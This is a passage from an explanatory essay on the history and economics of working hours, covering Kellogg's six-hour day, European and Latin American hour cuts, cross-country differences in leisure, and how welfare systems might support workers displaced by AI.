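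The new benefits made a shorter week harder to win because they raised the fixed cost of each employee, which gave companies more reason to prefer long hours to extra staff. Full employment also removed the argument that had carried the bill through the Senate, since there were few unemployed people to share work with. In 1956 Vice President Richard Nixon still promised Americans a four-day week in the near future.

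### Six hours at Kellogg's

Workers at the Kellogg cereal plant in Battle Creek, Michigan, had a thirty-hour week and repeatedly voted on whether to keep it. On 1 December 1930 the company's owner, W. K. Kellogg, and its president, Lewis Brown, replaced the plant's three eight-hour shifts with four six-hour shifts. They wanted to create jobs, and Brown had also taken an interest in the English soap manufacturer Lord Leverhulme, who argued that a six-hour day was good business.

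The US Women's Bureau sent investigators to the plant in 1932. Ethel Best reported their findings in *A Study of a Change from 8 to 6 Hours of Work* (1933), without naming the company. The number of women on the payroll rose by 39 per cent, from 298 to 415. Because each woman worked a quarter less, the women's combined hours rose by only about 4 per cent, so the company had mostly spread the existing work among more people. The company also saved money because it no longer needed meal breaks or a large cafeteria, and managers reported higher daily output.

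Kellogg's raised hourly rates by 12.5 per cent at once and by the same amount a year later. Even with both rises, a woman's basic pay for six hours was about 94 per cent of what she had earned in eight. The company also abolished the extra rate for evening and night work. Of 196 women whose pay records the investigators compared, 77 per cent earned less in April 1932 than in September 1930, most of them by under a fifth. Hunnicutt writes, in an article published by the Context Institute, that the second rise restored the old weekly wage, but for most of these women it did not. However, prices fell by about a sixth over the same period, so many of the women could still buy as much as before.

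The women liked the arrangement. Of 249 who had worked both schedules, 77 per cent preferred six hours, and most who did not said they missed the money. The change gave each of them about twelve extra hours a week, and Best reported the main use they made of the time:

| Main use of the extra time | Women |
|---|---|
| Home duties | 224 |
| Home duties and recreation | 69 |
| Recreation | 49 |
| Rest | 41 |
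| Self-improvement, including a new pursuit | 16 |

More than half of the women spent the time on home production, such as gardening, preserving food or doing washing they had previously sent out. Only 4 per cent mainly studied or took up something new, and none of them was married. One woman was learning to fly, and another earned money by singing on the radio. The investigators had no separate category for making art, so some of it may have been counted as recreation. The women worked a shorter day and kept most of their pay, which is close to what people now hope AI will bring.

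Decades later, Hunnicutt interviewed hundreds of people in Battle Creek and heard more about creative work. A woman he calls Susan Smith did her housework quickly so that she could read, walk and write. Others remembered sewing, gardening, or canning food with their sons, and several said these jobs felt nothing like factory work. Men recalled hunting, fishing, amateur sport and visiting friends. Hunnicutt also describes well-attended adult classes, some of them in the arts, but concedes he has no hard data on how use of libraries or recreation centres changed.

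Managers at Kellogg turned against the six-hour day before the workers did. W. K. Kellogg withdrew from running the company in the late 1930s, and his successors disliked the short shift, partly because the cost of benefits for each worker was rising. In a secret ballot in 1937, two thirds of the workers chose six hours. The plant switched to eight-hour shifts during the Second World War. After the war, the company offered generous pay to keep the longer shifts, but in 1946 some 87 per cent of women and 71 per cent of men voted to return to six hours.

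Within about a decade most of them had changed their minds. The company let each department decide, and one after another chose eight hours, which raised weekly pay by a third at the same hourly rate. By 1957 only about a quarter of the workforce, mostly women, still had the six-hour day. Senior men in skilled jobs led the change, and national union officials were happy to give up shorter hours for higher hourly pay. Many men told Hunnicutt that they had needed the money to buy things and keep up with their neighbours. Some were embarrassed to work shorter shifts than men at other local firms. Others hadn't known what to do at home. One said his wife "always found something for me to do".

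Hunnicutt concludes that values had changed, not needs. Managers praised work as the centre of life and dismissed free time as something for women, and television replaced much of what people had done with their evenings. In *Kellogg's Six-Hour Day*, Hunnicutt (1992) particularly emphasises the loss of management support. In a 1998 review of the book that followed, republished in MR Online's *Kellogg's Six-Hour Day*, Whaples proposes a simpler explanation. In the 1930s, and again in 1946 when soldiers came home wanting their old jobs, a short shift protected people from unemployment and helped their neighbours. Work was plentiful in the 1950s, so nobody had a reason to call people who wanted longer shifts "work hogs". Whaples also doubts the interviews because Hunnicutt did not consider whether the people who agreed to talk were typical, and because both camps had reworked their memories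 to justify their choices.

Both explanations are probably partly true, but Whaples's better explains the timing, since the vote swung as the fear of unemployment faded. It is less able to explain why many women kept the six-hour day for a quarter of a century after most men had given it up, although they had faced the same job market and the same company. The evidence is mixed for Schor's argument that employers never offer workers the choice. Workers who had tried the six-hour day defended it in 1946, even against extra pay, but most of them later gave it up for money.

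The end of the scheme is weak evidence of what people wanted, because in 1984 the company threatened to move most of the plant's jobs to other cities unless the last six-hour departments switched to eight hours. They voted to switch on 11 December 1984, according to Hunnicutt, though Whaples dates the last vote to 1985.

### What shorter weeks did to jobs and pay

When hours fell again in Europe, unions and governments once more justified the cut as a way to reduce unemployment. A firm that needs 3,900 hours of work a week needs 100 people on a 39-hour week and about 111 on a 35-hour week. But if the state or a union insists on the same weekly pay, each hour becomes 11 per cent more expensive. The firm may then hire nobody, because it sells less, buys machines or asks people to work faster.

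West German metalworkers went on strike for a 35-hour week in 1984 and won it in steps, starting with 38.5 hours in 1985 and reaching 35 a decade later. In *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?* (1999), the economist Jennifer Hunt compared industries that cut hours with those that did not. For each hour the unions took off the standard week, people worked 0.85 to 1 hour less. Hourly pay rose by an additional 2 to 3 per cent, so workers who kept their jobs gained free time while their monthly pay stayed about the same. Hunt found no sign that the cuts created jobs, and some evidence that they reduced employment.

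France cut its legal week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982 while protecting monthly pay. The economists Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz compared people who had been working 40 hours with people already working 36 to 39. The first group was more likely to be out of work a year later, with estimated job losses of 2 to 4 per cent. That is a large loss for a one-hour cut, and some of it may reflect other differences between the groups, though the researchers tried to allow for them.

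The French government went much further with the 35-hour week, which applied to firms with more than 20 employees from 2000 and to smaller ones from 2002. Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá used the delay to compare the two groups. In large firms, hourly pay rose, more people took second jobs, and some workers moved to small firms where they could work longer. Large firms also replaced some workers with unemployed people they could pay less. Overall employment did not change measurably. Economists writing in a journal of the French statistics office had credited the reform with about 350,000 jobs. However, the government had also cut employers' payroll taxes, and nobody has cleanly separated the two effects.

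The evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that shorter weeks create many jobs. Kellogg's did hire more people, but it accepted higher hourly costs and ran its machines nearly around the clock. Job creation might matter less to people hoping for free time than to governments, since laws and agreements in Germany and France did turn productivity gains into time off without cutting monthly pay. But if shorter hours also lead to job losses, the people who lose their jobs will have more free time without the income they would need to use it well.

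### Where attempts stand in late 2026

Spain tried to cut its legal working week from 40 hours to 37.5, but the lower house blocked the bill in September 2025 by 178 votes to 170. The Catalan party Junts joined the conservative People's Party and the far-right Vox in voting against it. According to ThePrint, opponents argued that small businesses would suffer. Spain in English (2025) reported that public employees and most staff of large companies already had a 37.5-hour week, so the bill would mostly have helped private-sector workers in farming, shops, hotels and restaurants.

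By August 2026 CCOO, one of Spain's main unions, considered the legal cut utopian and was turning to collective agreements, where the average agreed week was close to 39 hours, according to Qué!'s *Reducción jornada 37,5 horas* (2026). The measure lapsed when the government dissolved parliament in October. The People's Party won the election on 29 November and has a majority with Vox, as Euronews' *Spain's Popular Party wins election, secures majority with far-right Vox* (2026) reports. The People's Party prefers flexible schedules and "hour banks", which let an employer lengthen some weeks and shorten others, according to Qué!'s *Trabajo admite que la reducción de la jornada laboral queda pendiente* (2026). A general cut is therefore unlikely soon.

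Mexico started from a much longer week and has gone further. Its legal maximum is still 48 hours in 2026 but falls to 46 in January 2027, with no cut in pay, according to El Imparcial's *La jornada laboral de 40 horas ya es ley en México* (2026). It then drops by two hours each year, to 40 in 2030. Cuarto Poder's *Así aplica la reducción gradual de 2027* says that more than 13 million people will benefit and that employers must keep electronic records of when staff arrive and leave. Workers may still agree to overtime, up to a total of 56 hours a week. In 2030, however, an employer will have to pay double for the last eight hours of a 48-hour week, so that week will cost 40 per cent more than it does now, before any other pay rises.

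Chile passed a similar law in 2023, lowering its limit from 45 hours to 44 in 2024, 42 in 2026 and 40 in 2028. Starting in 2018, South Korea cut its maximum week in stages from 68 hours to 52, including overtime. Lee Jae-myung, now its president, promised in the 2025 election campaign to encourage a four-and-a-half-day week. The Mexican and Chilean reforms mostly bring in the 40-hour week that the United States and France adopted in the 1930s.

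American supporters of a 32-hour week have not come close to the Senate majority of 1933. In March 2024 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to lower the threshold for overtime pay from 40 hours to 32 over four years and bar employers from cutting pay to match. It did not pass. Sanders has since tied the idea to AI. In October 2025 the Democratic staff of the Senate committee on which he is the senior minority member published a report warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade, and recommended a 32-hour week in response. The journalist Elle Hunt (2025), in *Britons have just 23 hours of 'genuinely free' time a week*, makes the link to Kellogg's explicit, but observes that people seem to be using ChatGPT to do more work rather than finish earlier.

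The history suggests that AI would help Sanders's case most if it caused serious unemployment. The thirty-hour bill, the Kellogg's scheme, the German strikes and the French 35-hour week all began as ways to share scarce jobs. If AI makes people more productive while nearly everyone stays employed, the argument for sharing work weakens, as it did in the 1950s, and shorter hours would depend on workers wanting free time for its own sake.

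Some governments are loosening limits on working hours. Stephens (2025), in *Spanish parliament rejects shorter working-week bill*, notes that much of Europe is reconsidering them. In October 2025 the Greek parliament allowed employees to work up to 13 hours a day for a single employer on as many as 37 days a year, with extra pay and, officially, only if they agree. Germany's governing parties agreed in 2025 to replace the eight-hour daily limit, which dates from 1918, with a weekly one. France still has its 35-hour week, but since 2003 its governments have made it easier and cheaper for employers to use overtime, so for many French workers 35 hours is now when overtime begins rather than the length of the working week.

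## Why some countries and groups gained more free time than others

The average German worker put in 188 more hours a year than the average American in 1870, but 415 fewer in 2000. Both countries had similar machines by then, so something besides technology determined how much of the productivity gains became free time. Economists have proposed wages, voting rights, taxes, unions and unequal pay as explanations, and they disagree even about when the gap opened.

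### Europe and the settler countries before 1913

Most of the debate starts in the 1970s, when Americans began to work longer than Europeans. Huberman and Minns think it should start a century earlier. Their fourteen countries include three that Europeans had settled, Australia, Canada and the United States. Hours fell faster in Europe than in these three countries both before 1913 and after 1950. By 1900, Europeans had an average of 19 days off a year, compared with 8 in the settler countries.

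Huberman and Minns's figures show that Europeans began working fewer hours a year than people in the settler countries only in the mid-1970s. In 1870, Europeans worked about 280 hours a year more. The settler countries were about a third richer than Europe that year, but their people worked only about a tenth less. From this, Huberman and Minns conclude that the settlers worked too long for people with their incomes.

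To test this, they took 20,890 records of pay and hours from workplaces between 1870 and 1900 and estimated an equation of this form, which also allowed for sex:

log(weekly hours) = a + b × log(hourly wage) + c × (1 in a settler country, 0 in Europe)

They estimated b at −0.12, so a 10 per cent higher wage went with a 1.2 per cent shorter week, a difference of about 40 minutes. They estimated c at 0.095, so at the same wage settlers worked about 10 per cent longer, or nearly six more hours a week. Settler wages were roughly double European ones, which by itself would have shortened the week by about 8 per cent. The two effects almost cancelled, and the average week in both sets of records was about 60 hours. On this estimate, a German in the 1890s with American wages would have worked 57.5 hours a week instead of 63, and a Dane 54.7 instead of 57.6, while Americans worked 58.7.

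The size of the gap is uncertain. More than three quarters of the records are American, and when Huberman and Minns weighted countries by population, the settlers' extra hours fell to between 5 and 6 per cent.

They then looked for reasons. Unions were small before 1913, so they measured workers' political power by the share of adults who voted. In Europe this rose from 20 to 42 per cent between 1870 and 1910. Between 1890 and 1900, turnout that was 10 percentage points higher was associated with a working week about 0.9 per cent shorter in Europe. In Belgium, the right to vote spread from 8 to 90 per cent of men in that decade. The estimate implies that this should have shortened the Belgian week by almost five hours, about twice the fall that occurred by 1900, though laws may have taken time to work. The result is also fragile. It weakens by two fifths without Belgium, and there was no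 link in Europe over the whole period from 1870. Turnout has only one value for each country at a time, so the finding depends on about ten countries.

Huberman and Minns measured inequality by the gap between the highest and lowest wages in an occupation. Wider gaps were associated with longer working weeks in the United States and Canada, but with slightly shorter ones in Belgium, Denmark, Britain, Italy and Australia. Doubling the American measure lengthened the week by only about half a per cent. Wages explain far more of the differences in working hours than voting or inequality does.

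After these adjustments, settlers still worked about 7 per cent longer than Europeans on the same pay. Allowing for Protestantism and for primary schooling, which Huberman and Minns treat as a sign of a work ethic, cut the gap to about 4 per cent. They attribute the rest to local influences they cannot identify. They also warn that modern laws may have formalised older habits, in which case a country that adopted Germany's holidays might not end up with working hours as short as Germany's.

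### Taxes

The American economist Edward Prescott blamed taxes for the gap that opened after the 1970s. Prescott (2004), in *Why Do Americans Work So Much More than Europeans?*, assumed that people everywhere value free time equally and differ only in what they keep from an extra hour's work. His formula for weekly hours of paid work per person aged 15 to 64 is:

hours = 100 × 0.68 / (0.68 + 1.54 × c / (1 − τ))

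In Prescott's formula, 100 is about the number of usable hours in a week, 0.68 is labour's share of output, c is consumption as a share of output, and τ (tau) is the share of an extra dollar that goes to income, payroll and consumption taxes. The number 1.54 measures how much people value free time, and Prescott chose it to make his average prediction fit. For the United States in the mid-1990s, c was 0.81 and τ was 0.40, so the formula predicts 24.6 hours of work a week. Using Germany's τ of 0.59 and changing nothing else lowers the prediction to 18.3 hours.

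Taxes have such a large effect here because Prescott assumed that governments give most of the money back as benefits or services that people value as much as cash. Households are then no poorer, so they have no lost income to make up by working more, and they work less because an extra hour pays less.

| | Tax on extra earnings, 1970–74 | Actual hours (predicted) | Tax on extra earnings, 1993–96 | Actual hours (predicted) |
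|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 52% | 24.6 (24.6) | 59% | 19.3 (19.5) |
| France | 49% | 24.4 (25.4) | 59% | 17.5 (19.5) |
| Italy | 41% | 19.2 (28.3) | 64% | 16.5 (18.8) |
| United Kingdom | 45% | 25.9 (24.0) | 44% | 22.8 (22.8) |
| United States | 40% | 23.5 (26.4) | 40% | 25.9 (24.6) |

Prescott's tax formula matches German working hours very closely. For Italy in the early 1970s it is off by nine hours a week, and Prescott concedes that something other than taxes held hours down there. The formula predicts changes over time less well than it predicts the levels of the 1990s. British hours fell by three a week although the tax rate hardly moved. American hours rose by more than two a week, while the formula predicts a fall of almost two. Prescott says that married women did all the extra American work, and that the tax reforms of the 1980s probably cut the rate on a second earner's wages.

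### Unions and holiday laws

In *Work and Leisure in the United States and Europe* (2006), Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote objected that people respond less strongly to pay than Prescott's explanation requires. Economists measure this response as an elasticity, the percentage by which hours rise when take-home pay rises by 1 per cent. Prescott's formula implies an elasticity of about 0.77. Most studies of men find one near zero, and Alesina and colleagues think 0.18 is reasonable if people value what their taxes buy. For women the typical estimate is about 1. Taxes could therefore explain why fewer married women have jobs in Europe, but at most half of the overall gap in hours.

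They also followed up to 18 countries from 1960 to 1995. A tax rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 19 fewer hours of work a year per person. That figure fell to 7 hours after they controlled for union membership, and to 4, indistinguishable from zero, after they also controlled for laws against dismissal. By contrast, union membership 10 percentage points higher was associated with at least 27 fewer hours. The timing also counts against taxes as an explanation, because most of Europe's tax rises were over by the late 1980s but hours kept falling.

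Germans of working age, with or without jobs, worked on average 6.5 fewer hours a week than Americans. Alesina and colleagues attribute 44 per cent of that gap to fewer weeks of work a year, 31 per cent to fewer people having jobs, and 26 per cent to a shorter normal week. France is similar. In Italy, 59 per cent of the gap comes from lower employment, mainly among women, and mothers without paid work have not necessarily gained any leisure. Legally required holidays account for about 80 per cent of the difference in weeks worked between Europe and the United States, and about 30 per cent of the whole gap in hours.

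One explanation for why unions pushed for shorter hours begins with the economic shocks of the 1970s. A union in a shrinking industry tries to keep its members employed by dividing the remaining hours among them. In a country without strong unions, workers in that industry move to a growing one and may end up working longer hours.

Alesina and colleagues add that time off may be worth more when other people have it too. A choir can rehearse on Friday afternoons only if all its members are free then, which a law or national agreement can arrange but a singer negotiating alone with an employer cannot. They found that people in countries with more compulsory holiday were slightly happier, though they caution against basing policy on this result.

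Gethin and Saez reached a similar conclusion about taxes in *How Much Does the World Work?* (2026), which uses labour surveys covering 160 countries. People in high-tax countries work less, but the link disappears after allowing for limits on working hours and for how many workers have formal contracts. Their 2025 paper, *Global Working Hours*, reports that allowing for government benefits only partly removes the link. Countries tend to adopt high taxes, strong unions and strict rules together, so comparing countries cannot fully separate their effects. Still, laws that require holidays explain why so much of Europe's free time came as holidays, which a tax on wages does not.

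### Bigger rewards for long hours

Bell and Freeman think people work longer where promotion is worth more. NBER's *More Working Hours Raise Future Earnings* (2001) retells their comparison of two imagined workers, Hans and Hank. In Germany, Hans has secure work and health care, and his colleagues earn similar pay, so he would lose little by slacking. In the United States, Hank could lose his job and health insurance by slacking, or get a large pay rise by working hard.

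They estimate that an American who raises his hours by 10 per cent, from 2,000 a year to 2,200, can expect his future wages to be about 1 per cent higher. At $25 an hour, he earns $5,000 for the extra work and then 25 cents more for every later hour. A year of full-time education takes about 1,000 hours and raises earnings by about 5 per cent, so an hour of work raises future pay about as much as an hour of study. *The Incentive for Working Hard* (2001) also reports longer hours in occupations with more unequal pay, in both countries.

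Bell and Freeman's account helps to explain why more Americans than Germans in a 1997 survey wanted to work longer, although Americans already worked longer hours. It explains little about holidays, because a German cannot lawfully trade his whole minimum leave for a better chance of promotion. The estimated 1 per cent gain in pay from longer hours may also be too high, since ambitious people might stay late and also get rises they would have earned anyway. Holiday laws are the best-supported cause of the recent gap, and taxes probably kept some European women out of paid work. Bell and Freeman's account is most useful for explaining the hours of the Americans who work longest.

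### The educated lose their lead in leisure

A century ago the people with the most education had the most free time. *Post-industrious society* (Gershuny and Fisher, 2014) traced how this reversed. It used diaries from 16 countries over five decades, according to Future of Work Hub's summary, *Why work time will not disappear for our grandchildren* (2014). In Britain, highly educated men did less paid work than men with little education in 1974, but by 2014 they did about 13 minutes a day more, according to diary figures that Crafts reports. They live longer, though, so they can still expect more leisure over a lifetime.

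Kuhn and Lozano (2008) found in *The Expanding Workweek?* that employed men in the United States had become more likely to work over 48 hours a week since 1979. The increase was largest in the 1980s and among older, highly educated and well-paid men on salaries.

Kuhn and Lozano ruled out the business cycle and changes in the make-up of the workforce as the main causes. In a 2006 version of the paper, they argue instead that salaried men gained more from each hour beyond 40 while their pay for a 40-hour week barely changed. For example, a manager might earn $80,000 for a 40-hour week in both 1980 and 2000. Regularly working 50 hours might have raised his long-run pay to $85,000 in 1980 and $100,000 in 2000. He is no richer at 40 hours, so there is no income effect to make him work less, but working 40 hours instead of 50 would cost him $20,000 in 2000, up from $5,000 in 1980.

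In *Busyness as the badge of honour for the new superordinate working class*, the sociologist Jonathan Gershuny links the change to the growing importance of skills over property in deciding how well people live. A landowner could collect rent while he painted, but a surgeon earns only by operating, so being busy came to signal high status. British diaries from 1961 to 2001 showed the reversal. They showed little sign of the more tightly packed free time that Linder's theory of the harried leisure class would suggest.

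The change also widened income gaps. Costa (2000), in *The Wage and the Length of the Work Day*, found that low-paid workers in the 1890s partly made up for poor wages by working longer, but that differences in hours increased inequality between 1973 and 1991.

Many low-skilled workers have more free time than they want. Gershuny describes the least skilled as often "time rich" but underemployed, according to Nursery World's *To the point*. A shop assistant working 22 hours a week at $15 an hour earns $330, and would probably prefer another shift to another free afternoon. If her employer posts the rota only a few days ahead, to match staffing to customer numbers, she can't easily take a second job or commit to a weekly pottery class. Her time diary would show plenty of leisure, even though she couldn't plan how to use it.

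### Housework and the machines at home

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that household machines largely failed to give women more free time. The machines raised standards, so families changed their clothes more often and expected cleaner houses. They also replaced work that other people had done. Servants and commercial laundries disappeared, and the gas stove ended the need for men and boys to chop firewood.

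Suppose a woman spends four hours a week washing one load by hand, and a machine cuts that to one hour. If her family now gets through three loads a week, and she also washes a fourth load of sheets she used to send out, she still spends four hours on laundry. When shifts at Kellogg's got shorter, some of the women likewise went back to doing washing they had been sending to a laundry.

Ramey and Francis's measurements, some of which Crafts quotes, let us check Cowan's argument for the decades when electric appliances spread. These are hours a week for Americans aged 25 to 54:

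| | Women, 1930 | Women, 1970 | Men, 1930 | Men, 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 10.1 | 15.7 | 44.7 | 40.1 |
| Home production | 45.9 | 39.1 | 5.8 | 12.0 |
| Total | 56.0 | 54.8 | 50.5 | 52.1 |

Women's home production fell by about seven hours a week, so the machines did not make more work for them overall. But men's rose by six, and the combined total for an average man and woman barely changed, from 51.7 hours a week in 1930 to 51.1 in 1970. That supports Cowan's view that households used the machines mostly to do more. The figures for 1930 come from small samples, though, and families had other reasons to spend more time at home, such as caring for baby-boom children.

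In Aguiar and Hurst's figures, women's home production fell faster after 1965. Washing machines were already common by then, so women's move into paid jobs seems a more likely cause than new appliances. The machines may still have mattered, since holding a job while washing by hand would have been harder. Gershuny also disputed a later claim like Cowan's in *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work*, a reply to three other researchers.

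In the American figures, women's total work exceeded men's by 5.5 hours a week in 1930 and 2.7 in 1970. More recently, *Gender Symmetry, Gender Convergence and Historical Work-time Invariance in 24 countries* (Gershuny, 2018) found that men and women do similar totals of paid and unpaid work. Women still do more than 60 per cent of the unpaid work and less than 40 per cent of the paid work. They therefore have about as much free time as men but less money of their own to spend in it. Diary totals also don't show interruptions. A parent listening for a waking toddler may record a free evening but still find it hard to practise the violin.

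### Countries where long hours persist

The average worker worldwide works 43 hours a week, according to Gethin and Saez, and workers in middle-income countries such as India and Pakistan average over 45. As countries develop, teenagers and people over 60 work much less. Gethin and Saez attribute this to schools and public pensions, because income no longer predicts hours at those ages after they account for both. Between the ages of 20 and 59, people in rich and poor countries do about the same amount of paid work. Men's hours fall with development and women's rise, as they did in the United States, and in many regions the two changes exactly offset each other.

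Bick and colleagues found that hours fall much more steeply between poor and rich countries, which is hard to reconcile with this result. Both studies, however, find that people with jobs work longest in middle-income countries.

Gethin and Saez conclude that policy affects working hours much more than income does. This may understate the role of income, since a poor government needs growth before it can pay for schools and pensions. Still, their conclusion suggests that a productivity boom alone would not shorten the working week of a street trader in Lagos or a garment worker in Lahore. Limits on hours and rights to paid leave mostly help people with formal contracts, which many workers in poorer countries do not have.

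### Who would gain time from AI

If AI follows the same pattern, pensioners would gain the most free time, along with workers in countries where laws or unions turn productivity gains into longer holidays. American professionals would gain little. People on low hourly wages might get fewer shifts, which would mean unwanted free time and less pay.

There is a good argument that AI will be different, because it has reached office work first. The people who work longest now are mostly well-paid office staff, so they have the most hours to give up and can best afford to do so. A lawyer who earns $200,000 for a five-day week could drop to four days and still have $160,000, and many would like to. In *Should Friday be the New Saturday?*, Jarosch, Pilossoph and Swaminathan (2025) estimated that a shorter working week in Germany would most benefit workers who were married, female, middle-aged, college-educated,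 white-collar or well paid. But the best length they calculated was 37 hours, far longer than a three-day week.

Whether the lawyer takes her Fridays off depends on how AI changes the reward for long hours. If it lets the best lawyers handle twice as many clients, reaching the top will pay more, and Kuhn and Lozano's explanation implies that she will work longer. The time diaries studied by Jiang and colleagues are consistent with this, since people in jobs exposed to AI worked longer after ChatGPT appeared. If AI instead does most of her work cheaply, long hours will stop paying off, and she may well work less but also earn less.

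The *Financial Times* article *Are we about to enter an age of leisure?* notes that the Netherlands has moved towards a four-day week and has the shortest working hours in the European Union, while the United States is probably the last place to expect an age of leisure. It also suggests that robots may change mines and warehouses more than generative AI changes offices. In that case, much of the new free time would go to low-paid workers who had lost shifts.

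## Whether welfare systems would support people without work

A clerk who loses her job to software gains more free time than any campaign for shorter hours ever won, but she also loses her wage. Whether she can afford to spend the next year writing a novel depends on what income replaces it. Tabarrok's two outcomes, 40 per cent unemployment and a three-day week for everyone, would be much more alike if governments replaced most of the lost pay for as long as people were out of work. Most rich countries replace part of it, for a limited time, and only for people who are looking for another job.

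### How benefits for working-age people function

Governments support people out of work mainly through unemployment insurance and means-tested benefits. Insurance goes to people who have paid contributions, whatever their savings. It usually replaces a share of their former pay and stops after some months. Means-tested benefits go to households whose income and savings fall below a limit. They are usually lower but can continue for years. If an unemployed clerk's husband earns £45,000 a year, she still receives insurance payments, but she probably gets no means-tested benefit because officials count his salary as partly hers.

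Means tests also reduce what people gain from selling their art. Universal credit, Britain's main means-tested benefit, falls by 55p for each extra pound of earnings, though some claimants can earn a certain amount first. Once the reduction applies, a claimant who makes a £100 profit on a painting keeps £45 of it.

Both kinds of benefit usually come with conditionality, meaning rules that make a payment depend on working, seeking work or proving incapacity. The state has much the same problem as the employer in Jiang and colleagues' model. Officials can see whether the clerk has a job but not how hard she is looking for one, so they ask her to record her applications and attend interviews, and they cut her payment if she doesn't, even if she spent the week working on her novel.

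Economists compare countries by the net replacement rate, the share of take-home income that a person keeps after losing a job:

| | Income kept after two months | Income kept after a year | Jobseekers receiving benefits, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 66% | 60% | around 60% or more |
| United Kingdom | 17% | 16% | about 30% |
| United States | 40% or more | 9% | 11% |

The one-year figures come from Voronoi's *Ranking Unemployment Benefits Across the OECD* and are for a single, childless person who had earned two thirds of the average wage. At those rates, if the clerk had taken home 2,000 a month in her own currency, she would have 1,200 in Germany, 320 in Britain and 180 in the United States. The two-month figures for Germany and Britain come from Euronews (2023). The American two-month figure comes from the University of Bath's *How generous is the British welfare state?* and is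 for an average earner in 2019, so the columns are only roughly comparable. The last column comes from the OECD's *Benefit Reforms for Inclusive Societies in the United States*.

American support falls sharply within the year because unemployment insurance lasts at most 26 weeks in most states, and many states have cut its length or level since the Great Recession, according to the OECD. Once insurance ends, a single person gets little except help with food. German insurance lasts a year for most workers under 50, so German support also drops soon after the twelfth month.

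Britain looks worst partly because these calculations leave out help with rent. When rent support is included, a single person on the average wage keeps 40 per cent of their income when out of work, against an OECD average of 59 per cent, according to the Resolution Foundation's *From safety net to springboard*. Britain and Germany also differ for historical reasons. Germany built its system in the late nineteenth century on benefits that rise with earnings, whereas Britain adopted flat payments at subsistence level following William Beveridge's report of 1942.

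If AI removed jobs permanently, support after several years would matter more than support in the first few months. Economists at the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a London research group, report that across the OECD a single homeowner on the average wage keeps an average of 55 per cent of their income just after losing a job and 22 per cent after five years. In Britain the figure is 12 per cent at both points. Families keep more of their income when a partner is still earning. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2025) found that British families lose nearly a fifth of their income after a job loss. Selçuk Bedük, one of the researchers, considers a new job the most effective remedy, but new jobs would be hardest to find if machines were doing the work.

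The OECD also finds that safety-net benefits alone do not lift anyone out of poverty in any member country. On average, a single person receiving them would also need to work about ten hours a week at the average wage to escape poverty. That is less than Keynes's fifteen-hour week and would leave a good deal of time for painting. But benefit offices generally treat ten hours of work as a step towards full-time work, so a person who wanted to stay at ten hours in order to paint would usually have to keep looking for more work.

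### Why the jobless have weak political support

In 1601, English law already distinguished poor people who could not work from those who could. After 1834, Parliament wanted relief for those who could work to be less attractive than the life of the worst-paid labourer, and this relief was often available only inside a workhouse. According to the Dutch sociologist Wim van Oorschot, people today judge those in need by whether they are to blame for it, how great the need is, whether they belong to the same group as the person judging, whether they seem grateful, and whether they have contributed or will do so later. In European surveys from around 1999, people ranked the elderly as most deserving of help, closely followed by the sick and disabled, with the unemployed lower and immigrants last.

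A pensioner passes these tests easily. Her age excuses her from work, she has paid contributions for decades, and officials can check her date of birth. A healthy man of 35 who paints all day fails most of them, and officials can't easily check whether he could have found a job. Automation might make people less likely to blame him, since it is hard to call someone lazy when software has visibly taken over his whole occupation, but it would do little to satisfy those who ask what he gives back.

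Welfare states depend heavily on taxing wages. In 2025 income tax and social contributions took more than 45 per cent of the cost of employing a single average earner in Germany, according to the OECD. Suppose an employer there spends €60,000 a year on a clerk, of which the state receives €27,000. The employer replaces her with foreign software costing €10,000 and makes €50,000 more profit, which Germany taxes at roughly 30 per cent. The state now receives €15,000, a loss of €12,000 a year before it pays the clerk any benefit. It will lose more if the software company can move its profits to a country with lower taxes.

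This is a strong objection to relying on today's taxes but a weaker one to supporting people without work. In the example, the country produces as much as before with less labour, so it can still afford to pay the clerk. The government would have to raise taxes on profits, property or spending, and the people who pay those taxes would have to be willing to support her.

### What American factory workers received

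The closest recent parallel to mass displacement is the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports. *The China Syndrome*, by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, compared local areas that made the same kinds of goods as China with areas that did not, between 1990 and 2007. It used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to separate the effect of Chinese competition from changes in American demand. Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment. In the areas exposed to it, unemployment rose, wages fell, and more people stopped looking for work.

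Government payments in those areas rose too, but they replaced only about a sixth of the lost wages. For each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, wage income fell by about $550 per working-age adult. Payments such as disability benefits, pensions, medical care and unemployment insurance rose by about $58 a year per resident, or roughly $90 per working-age adult.

Congress had created Trade Adjustment Assistance for these workers, to pay for retraining and for income support while they trained. The programme accounted for about 23 cents of the $58. Workers had to apply as a group and show that they had lost their jobs because of trade, and many never did. Far more of the money came through disability and retirement benefits, which people often claim for the rest of their lives. Congress let the programme's authority lapse in July 2022, and the Department of Labor then stopped approving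 new groups of workers. A similar scheme for people who lose work to AI would also have difficulty proving why they lost it, because it is rarely possible to show that an employer dismissed staff for a single reason.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that exposed areas still had fewer people in work and lower income per person in 2019, even though the growth in import competition had levelled off by 2010. Government payments rose modestly, mostly through Social Security and Medicare, which largely serve older people.

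A critique published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that readers have misunderstood this research, which compares some areas with others and does not measure the total effect of trade. Every area gained from cheaper goods, for instance, so the exposed ones may have lost less in absolute terms than the comparison implies. This is a fair criticism of the evidence on trade, but it does little to change the conclusion about the welfare system, which still left exposed areas much further behind than others.

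### Cuts and tighter rules in 2025 and 2026

The tax and spending law that President Trump signed in July 2025 extended work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. Medicaid doesn't provide an income, but Americans who lose their jobs often lose their employer's health insurance too. According to PBS News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over timing of new work requirements* (2026), recipients in states that expanded the programme to more low-income adults will have to work or volunteer for 80 hours a month or attend school at least half-time. A self-employed artist can also qualify by earning at least $580 a month, the equivalent of 80 hours at the federal minimum wage.

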